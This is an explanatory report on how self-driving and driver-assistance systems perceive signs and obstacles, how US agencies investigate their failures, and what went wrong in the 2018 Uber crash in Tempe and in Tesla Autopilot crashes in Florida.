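# Safety failures of autonomous vehicles in interpreting road signs and responding to unexpected obstacles

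## How a self-driving car reads the road, and how its failures become known

A self-driving car uses computers to steer, brake and watch the road in place of a human driver. Engineers call the hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). It does all the driving within set conditions, and no human is expected to take over. Far more cars have driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the best-known operator of driverless cars in the United States and had counted more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Tesla is the best-known seller of driver assistance.

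Both kinds of system failed in public between 2016 and 2026, in vehicles that drove past stopped school buses and road-closure signs, entered floodwater, and hit pedestrians, poles and trucks. Some of these failures began with poor sensor data, some with software that misinterpreted the data, and some with software that interpreted the data correctly but chose the wrong action. Distinguishing these causes requires some knowledge of how the systems work and who investigates their failures.

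### Who is driving

The usual terms for how a human and a machine share the driving come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators cite as J3016. Its six levels of automation differ in who steers, who watches the road and who responds when something fails.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Coping with a failure | Conditions |
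|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Any |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. Level 3 does not fit the plain definition of an automated driving system (ADS) well, because a person must be ready to take over, and the system only has to keep driving for several seconds after alerting them. Automatic emergency braking, which acts briefly before a likely crash, does not count as driving automation.

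A level describes a division of labour and says little about skill. The maker assigns it. Someone who stops watching while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver under the standard, only a neglectful one. SAE International also accepts that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events. So when a Level 2 car runs into a stationary truck, its maker can answer that the human was there to catch exactly that. The operator of a Level 4 car has no such answer. (Whether humans can really keep up that kind of watch for hours is a different question, and a sore one.)

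Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to work. One domain might cover only motorways in fair weather, another a mapped part of one city at any hour. Under the standard, Level 3 and 4 systems are expected to monitor these limits themselves and operate only within them, but Level 2 systems are not. Conditions can change during a trip, such as when rain starts or the lane lines fade. If a Level 4 system can't continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, whether off the road or in the lane.

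### One stop sign and one bag in the lane

Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a junction with a stop sign, and a suitcase-sized bag has fallen into its lane shortly before the junction.

Three kinds of sensor may detect road signs and obstacles. Cameras record colour and lettering, so only they can really read a sign. Lidar sends out laser light and times the reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo (2021), a description of the company's perception software, gives its lidar's range as up to 300 metres, in daylight or darkness. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Waymo's cars carry all three. Tesla relies on cameras, so its software has to work out distance from the images.

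The perception stage turns this data into a list of objects, signs and signals, each with a position and a type. Traffic sign recognition finds the red octagon in the image, then identifies its meaning. A camera alone can mistake an image of a stop sign for a real one, since both are red and octagonal. Waymo gives the examples of a sign reflected in a shop window and one printed in an advertisement on the back of a bus. The lidar points show a flat pane of glass or the rear of a vehicle where the camera image suggests a sign on a post, so the software can discard the detection. For the bag, lidar records a cluster of points above the road surface and the camera records its appearance, but neither measures its weight.

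The software also tracks objects over time, because detections from a single instant are not enough to drive by. It matches each new detection to an earlier one and computes speed and direction from the sequence. The sign and the bag stay still, but a dog about the size of the bag would probably move. Tracking also lets the software account for objects it can no longer see. If a car disappears behind a lorry while overtaking it, Waymo's software still treats the car as possibly present before a lane change.

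Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. The stop sign matters to prediction because signs affect how everyone else at the junction behaves. In an account of its maps, Waymo (2020) describes a car on the crossing road that is approaching its own stop sign too fast to obey it, and the software can respond before that car enters the junction. The bag matters too, because the driver in the next lane may swerve around something similar.

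The planner then chooses a path and a speed by weighing competing goals and risks. The law is fairly clear that a car at a stop sign must stop at the line and give way before going, but no law settles what to do about a bag in the road. The planner can brake, change lanes or drive over it, and the best choice depends on what the bag contains, the traffic behind and the confidence level of the perception system's output. The last stage, control, converts the chosen path into steering angle, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second.

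When the planner has no acceptable option, a driverless car can ask for remote assistance, which is information or advice from a distant person while the automated driving system continues to do all the driving. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and instructs the system to go on. SAE's standard distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the distant person steers and brakes in real time. Remote assistance adds human judgement, but the assistant sees the scene only through cameras and may give a wrong answer.

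### What engineers write and what the system learns

Machine learning was a natural fit for perception because nobody can write rules that describe a stop sign in every light, at every angle and behind every kind of branch. Engineers instead train a model on many labelled examples. By 2021 Waymo was also using learned models for prediction and planning. Engineers have kept hand-written rules longest in areas already defined by rules or equations, such as traffic law, the physics of braking and much of control.

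In older systems, people also designed the interface between the stages. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025) explains that a programmer decided which facts about a vehicle to pass on, such as its type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. The later stages never received anything the programmer left out. Newer designs pass on a string of numbers for each object, and training determines what those numbers encode. The numbers can carry more information, such as the angle of a pedestrian's head, but an engineer can't read them directly.

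In end-to-end training, engineers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving path, so that they can use errors in the final path to adjust every earlier part. Tesla replaced its older code with a system of this type, and the British company Wayve also trains a single large model for the entire task. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, conceded that the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but said Tesla left it because "codifying human values was really difficult".

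Waymo's system falls between modular and end-to-end designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three large components. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need wider knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car has room to drive past, but this model can signal it to turn around. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. All three components are trained together end to end, but the system still produces an explicit list of objects that engineers can check.

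Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard validation layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that fail. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it too combines learning with rules.

People disagree about how much the architecture matters, and most of them have a commercial interest in the answer. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that rivals' single end-to-end systems introduce risks because even the best AI models still produce false outputs. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences are probably smaller than either camp admits, and notes that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system". The explicit list does make failures easier to explain, however.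 If a car runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether the sign was on the list, and so tell a perception error from a planning error. Without such a list, the engineer has to infer the cause from the car's behaviour or rerun the scene with small changes.

### The stored map

Many driverless cars have a stop sign on their map before they reach it. Before opening service in a city, Waymo drives sensor-equipped cars down each street, builds a detailed map from the data and tests it. The map includes lane lines, crosswalks, traffic signals, speed limits and stop signs. Waymo uses the map as an input alongside the sensors and says that it frees computing power for whatever is new on the road.

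The map gives the car a second source of information about signs. If a parked truck hides a permanent stop sign, the car can still stop because the map contains the sign. The map should also limit the damage from an adversarial example, at least if the planner gives it enough weight. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned model misreads it, such as a stop sign with carefully placed stickers.

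Maps do not include temporary signs and barriers, such as a stop sign on a folding stand, a closure board or a row of cones, and may show a closed lane as open. The car's perception system must then detect the change and override the map without other help. A map can also still show a stop sign that the city has removed.

To handle such mismatches, Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the map. If the software finds a change, the car adjusts or takes another route and sends the information to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Waymo adds permanent changes to the map, in some cases after a human check. A car that fails to detect a closure will not reroute around it or alert the fleet. Waymo describes how the system is meant to work but gives no figures on how often the comparison succeeds.

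### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to react to a real hazard or sign, and a false alarm is a reaction to one that is not there. A car could avoid misses by braking for everything, but it would then brake for many harmless things. Waymo (2021) mentions steam rising from utility holes in San Francisco, which a car can drive through and radar helps distinguish from an obstacle. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, hundreds of mannequins outside the shops look a lot like pedestrians about to cross.

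When hazards are rare, even an accurate detector can make a car brake needlessly more often than correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets 1,000 harmless objects for each real hazard, and that its detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. For each real hazard, the car will brake correctly 0.99 times on average and needlessly 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 times, so only about one braking in eleven is for a real hazard. Few people would ride in such a car, and drivers behind it would often run into it.

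Engineers can require more certainty before the car brakes. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the wrongly flagged share to 0.1% but also lowers the share of hazards caught to 90%. Needless braking falls to once per real hazard, but the detector now misses one hazard in ten instead of one in a hundred. The threshold changes only the balance between these two kinds of error, and the right balance depends on how much harm each does. A needless stop is a nuisance at walking pace but can cause a crash on a motorway, as can a missed hazard.

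A second sensor helps, within limits. Suppose a car has two detectors of the original quality whose errors are independent. If it brakes only when both detect a hazard, needless braking drops to once per ten real hazards, but misses rise to almost 2%. If it brakes when either detects one, misses drop to one in 10,000, but needless braking doubles to about twenty times per real hazard. Good fusion software does better than both rules by weighing the confidence of each sensor's detections. But real errors are seldom independent. A thin, dark object may reflect little light back to either a camera or a lidar, and a second sensor then helps much less than in this example.

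The car can also wait for more evidence, but that leaves it less distance in which to react. At 65 miles per hour, it travels nearly 15 metres in half a second.

After a maker fixes a car's failure to detect an obstacle, the car may also stop for similar but harmless objects. Makers seldom give the rate of these false stops when they announce such a fix.

### How failures become known

No one outside the company can see a robotaxi's sensor logs, so public knowledge of failures in the United States depends heavily on two federal agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the regulator and can demand information, investigate defects and compel recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency with no power to regulate. It investigates selected crashes and other incidents, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations.

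Crash reports are the broadest source of information about these failures. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies it names (106 in May 2026) to report certain crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the ADS or Level 2 system was running at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company must report such a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and most crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for false or late reports.

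These reports establish that a company had word of a crash and roughly what it involved, but not what caused it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them as an early warning, based on allegations that need not have been verified. They don't include mileage, so calculating a crash rate requires figures from elsewhere. They also exclude near-misses and cases where a car runs a red light or passes a school bus without contributing to a collision. Crash counts for ADS and Level 2 systems can't be soundly compared, because a minor scrape is often reportable for an ADS but not for Level 2. NHTSA has also found that companies filed driver-assistance systems as automated ones, and vice versa. A company may ask to keep confidential the entries that would explain the most, which are its narrative of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

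When crash reports, owner complaints or news stories suggest a pattern, NHTSA can open a defect investigation. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to a fuller engineering analysis. During the investigation, the agency can request information that the crash reports lack, including mileage and technical detail. NHTSA opens an investigation before it has determined whether a defect exists. If it later closes the investigation without further action, that does not prove there was no defect.

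A recall is the maker's formal report to NHTSA that a safety defect exists, together with a remedy. US law treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so faulty software can be recalled, and the repair is a code change that usually reaches the car over the air. The company can file the report after making the repair. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for example, Waymo reported on 10 December 2025 a fault in how 3,067 of its cars behaved around stopped school buses, and it had finished installing the correction on 17 November. Such a filing is often the best public account of what the software did wrong, with dates and version numbers, and a company has legal reasons to get it right. It is still the company's own account, and although it shows that the company installed a remedy, only later driving can show whether the remedy worked.

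NTSB investigations are the most thorough. Staff collect vehicle data, video and interviews, and they examine the operator's procedures, the human in the seat and the road as well as the software. The companies involved usually take part as parties to the investigation, which gives investigators access to engineers and data. Early releases, such as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), carry a warning that the facts may change. A final report commonly takes a year or more, and by then the company may have replaced the software several times. The Board also chooses its cases, so even a thorough report can explain one event well without showing how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The Board makes recommendations to companies, states and NHTSA, which may decline to follow them.

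## The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors, computers and software, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during testing its operators had much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

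The public account of this crash is unusually complete because Uber gave investigators its sensor data and a playback of the last seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software computed at each step. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The sensors tracked her from then on, but the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

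### The last 5.6 seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The car was traveling at close to the 45 mph limit in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg came from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
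| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
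| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car slowed because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. Its planning software had scheduled the gentle slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner plotted a path to the right of Herzberg, treating her as a stationary object. But she was walking from left to right, into that path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the path was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

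### Why the software did not predict a crossing

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The class supplied a likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be travelling along that lane. The history showed where the object had been going.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history and treated it as new. Each change left the software with only one position for Herzberg, so after most changes it predicted that she would stay where she was. It could predict movement only after further detections under the same class, and her class kept changing for more than a second.

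The class "other", for unknown objects, caused a further problem. The software assigned these objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. So each time the label changed to "other" before Herzberg reached the car's lane, the software treated her as a stationary object outside the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards that lane.

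The lost history probably explains only part of the error. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified the object as a bicycle, so it had a full second of positions for an object moving sideways across the road. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to that class than to the movement the sensors had measured.

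Even the right class would have been only a partial help, because the software gave no goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could project a crossing path from the pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. (One passage in the report attributes the misclassification itself to the missing crosswalk. The report's analysis connects crosswalks only with prediction, which fits its description of the design better.)

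Uber's software had no model of jaywalking, although the company trained its operators to expect it, using motorised dummies on a closed track. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing away from crosswalks.

### The one-second braking delay

Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which braking changes, above 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

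Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might have made the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable for an unfinished system. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It is unclear from the report whether needless braking played a part. However, a car moving at 43 mph travels 19 metres during a one-second delay.

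If braking within the same limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The one-second delay began only when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. By the end of the delay, the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. It could therefore brake hard only if the situation had eased during the delay, for instance because the object had moved away. If a person stayed in the car's path, the operator was the only remaining protection.

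### The last moment to brake

The report's figures give a rough estimate of when braking had to begin. At 44.8 mph the car was covering 20 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². In that time the car would slow by ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travel 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.7 metres. Stopping from the remaining 15.1 m/s would take another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 metres. The total is 42 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed.

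The table below compares this result with two kinds of harder braking. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². The last column adds a one-second delay.

| Braking | Distance to stop | Latest moment without a delay | Latest moment with a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's limits on braking and jerk | 42 m | 2.1 s before impact | 3.1 s before impact |
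| 7 m/s² immediately | 29 m | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |
| 0.92 g immediately | 22 m | 1.1 s | 2.1 s |

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Under Uber's limits on braking, it needed to do so at least 2.1 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time, or 3.1 seconds with the one-second delay. The 3.1-second figure is somewhat hypothetical, because the software would have braked normally, without the delay, for a hazard it recognised more than 2.1 seconds ahead.

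Removing the delay alone would not have stopped the car in time. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Braking from there within Uber's limits would only have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the jerk limit kept the first second of braking gentle.

The car's full braking force would have made far more difference. At 0.92 g, the car could stop from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance available. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but at low speed. It may not have needed to stop completely, because slowing down would have given her more time to walk clear.

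Late recognition was the larger fault. Lidar detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, three seconds before the last moment the car could have braked within Uber's own limits. If the software had linked her successive positions and projected her path, it would have had time to confirm the hazard and brake before the situation became an emergency.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a human drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module could not rank competing commands from two systems.

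Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the runs without a collision, the car slowed enough for her to move out of its path.

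These results come from the system's maker, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo also designed the pedestrian function to work at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. However, a physical test was consistent with the results. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle at the speed of the Tempe car, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

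The NTSB criticized Uber for not replacing everything City Safety could do, though it did not object to switching the factory system off. A stock Volvo would brake hard to soften a crash it could not prevent, but Uber's far more elaborate system would not.

### The operator and her supervisors

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. Video from a camera facing her shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged unusual events, but its data show no interaction.

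Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", ABC15 reported. In footage from the car's forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at the hour of the crash could see much better than the footage suggests. In a test there, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a person in dark clothing from 637 feet away.

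The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The estimate looks cautious because it appears to use the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop as the warning time required, although a car braking steadily covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at its original speed.

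The investigators called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable system gradually stop checking it. She had completed this route in automated mode 73 times. The investigators had also found complacency in crashes of cars with driver assistance. Research in other fields shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer.

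Uber had made the operator's task harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and another to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, kept two people in each car, according to Fortune (2019).

Managers seldom watched the camera footage to check that operators were paying attention, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. They had reason to check more often, because the footage they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

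The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. The unit applied its own drug-testing policy only sporadically. The NTSB described this as an inadequate safety culture and held that it had helped create the conditions for Vasquez's long distraction.

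### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no delay, a car that recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg, but at a little over 20 mph.

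City Safety now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber resolved both of the old technical objections by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. A new safety department took over training and operational safety.

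There is little evidence that the software fix worked. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that this version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also said that the software predicted her crossing and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have been early enough to avoid the collision by a wide margin. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers had had six months to study, and one success can't show how the software would handle a different person on a different road.

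Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, based on driving at up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. The software can therefore wait much longer before braking at the lower speed, so the result is little evidence of whether Uber could have done without the delay on a 45 mph road.

### A human, software or organisational failure

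The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Her blood contained methamphetamine, though investigators could say only that it had possibly affected her judgement. The median had signs against crossing but also a brick path that looked like a walkway. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

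In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. She handled the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with the company, and she made her decision eight months before the Board published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

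Vasquez can reasonably be blamed, because watching the road was her main duty, she knew that Uber banned phones, and she had enough time to act. But she was working alone and almost unsupervised at a task that people are known to do badly. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job was.

The case for blaming the software rests on the timeline. No sensor failed, and the software worked as Uber had designed it, but it could not represent a person walking a bicycle across a road. The usual reply is that developers test unfinished software because it still makes mistakes. NTSB largely accepted this and judged the danger by the safeguards around the software, which were Uber's responsibility. Uber had switched off the factory braking, delayed its own, removed the second operator and rarely checked on Vasquez, the one who remained. It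 could explain each choice separately, but together they left one person as the only safeguard. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and saw complacency in Uber's managers as well as in Vasquez.

Any one of three safeguards would probably have prevented Herzberg's death or made it much less likely: an attentive operator, the factory braking, or software that kept its tracking history and expected people to cross. Asking which failure was decisive therefore doesn't settle the dispute. But Uber controlled the software and the factory braking, and it decided how many people sat in the car and how closely anyone supervised them. That makes the organisational explanation the strongest, although it does not excuse Vasquez. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe under the same rules and reviewed so little of their footage that nobody can say how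 unusual her behaviour was.

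## Tesla and Xiaomi driver assistance and stationary obstacles on fast roads, 2016–2026

Uber paid and trained Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road while its software drove. People who buy a car with driver assistance take on much the same job, usually without training and often at higher speeds. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. From 2016, cars using Autopilot repeatedly hit large objects that an attentive person could have seen for several seconds, including trucks crossing the road and parked fire engines.

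### Two trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The weather was clear and the sun was behind the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data showed no sign that the software had detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control held the car's speed, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

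Tesla had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected something in the car's path that it could not classify, the radar had to detect it too before the car would brake. The images that investigators recovered from the car's camera did not cover the Williston crash, so it remains unknown which step failed. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed reported that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was meant to handle crossing traffic. In track tests, neither a Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

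The driver could have seen the truck from the crest of a hill 1,132 feet away, up to 10.4 seconds before impact. He neither braked nor steered. NHTSA found that his last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and followed six of them with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so he evidently touched the wheel each time and let go again.

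The second crash happened nearly three years later, shortly before dawn on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on a highway when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway at about 11 mph. Again the car went under the trailer, its roof came off and its driver died. This time investigators had video from the car. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told them that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that the camera's detections never matched the radar's. Tesla added that its emergency braking was not designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

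The Delray Beach driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact, and the system detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla had shortened the intervals between warnings after Williston, but at 69 mph the first warning still came after about 25 seconds, enough time for the car to travel almost half a mile. The stricter rule that European regulators were then introducing would not have helped either, because it required a warning after 15 seconds, about twice as long as this driver had his hands off the wheel.

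The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to act. Security footage supports this, though the margin was small. Another car passed in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck then began to cross. A car travels 123 metres in 4 seconds at 69 mph. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 106 metres to stop. But the driver probably did not need to stop completely, because the car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, and at 11 mph the rest of the trailer would have cleared the lane in about two seconds.

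The second crash resembled the first because the conditions that allowed the first were still in place. The emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic, the driver monitoring measured only force on the steering wheel, and Autopilot still worked on roads with cross traffic. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the Delray Beach highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla's software did classify roads, and it had capped the Williston driver's speed at 5 mph above the limit on an undivided part of his route. On the divided highway where he died, it would have allowed up to 90 mph, although vehicles could cross that highway too.

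### Why stationary and crossing objects are hard to detect at speed

A car's radar measures how fast an object is getting closer, using the shift in frequency of the reflected wave. When the car is traveling at 70 mph, every stationary object straight ahead approaches at 70 mph, whether it is a parked fire engine, a bridge or an overhead sign. Older car radars also measured height poorly, so they could not reliably tell a sign above the road from a truck standing on it. To keep the car from braking for bridges, engineers programmed the software to discount radar returns from objects it had never recorded moving. A vehicle that slows to a stop ahead is easier to detect, because the radar has already tracked it in motion.

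A radar of this kind measures how fast the gap to an object is closing, and a crossing truck's own motion barely changes that speed. If a car travels at speed *v* and a truck crosses at right angles at speed *u*, at an angle *θ* from the car's direction of travel, the gap closes at *v* cos *θ* + *u* sin *θ*. Only the second term distinguishes the truck from the ground beneath it. That term is about 1 mph when the truck is moving at 11 mph and is 5 degrees off centre, and zero when the truck is directly ahead, so the side of a trailer can resemble a fixed structure to the radar.

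The car then has to rely on the camera to recognise the object or estimate its distance. A detector trained mostly on the backs of vehicles may fail to recognise the long, blank side of a trailer. Distance is also hard to estimate from far away, because an object straight ahead grows slowly in the image. A fire engine 2.5 metres wide spans about 1.2 degrees at 120 metres, and about 1.4 degrees half a second later, when the car is 15 metres closer.

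Tesla required the camera and radar to agree, so if either sensor missed an obstacle, the car might not brake. Lidar and newer radars that measure height can help because they show that something is standing on the road. The software must still trigger braking early, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

### Parked emergency vehicles

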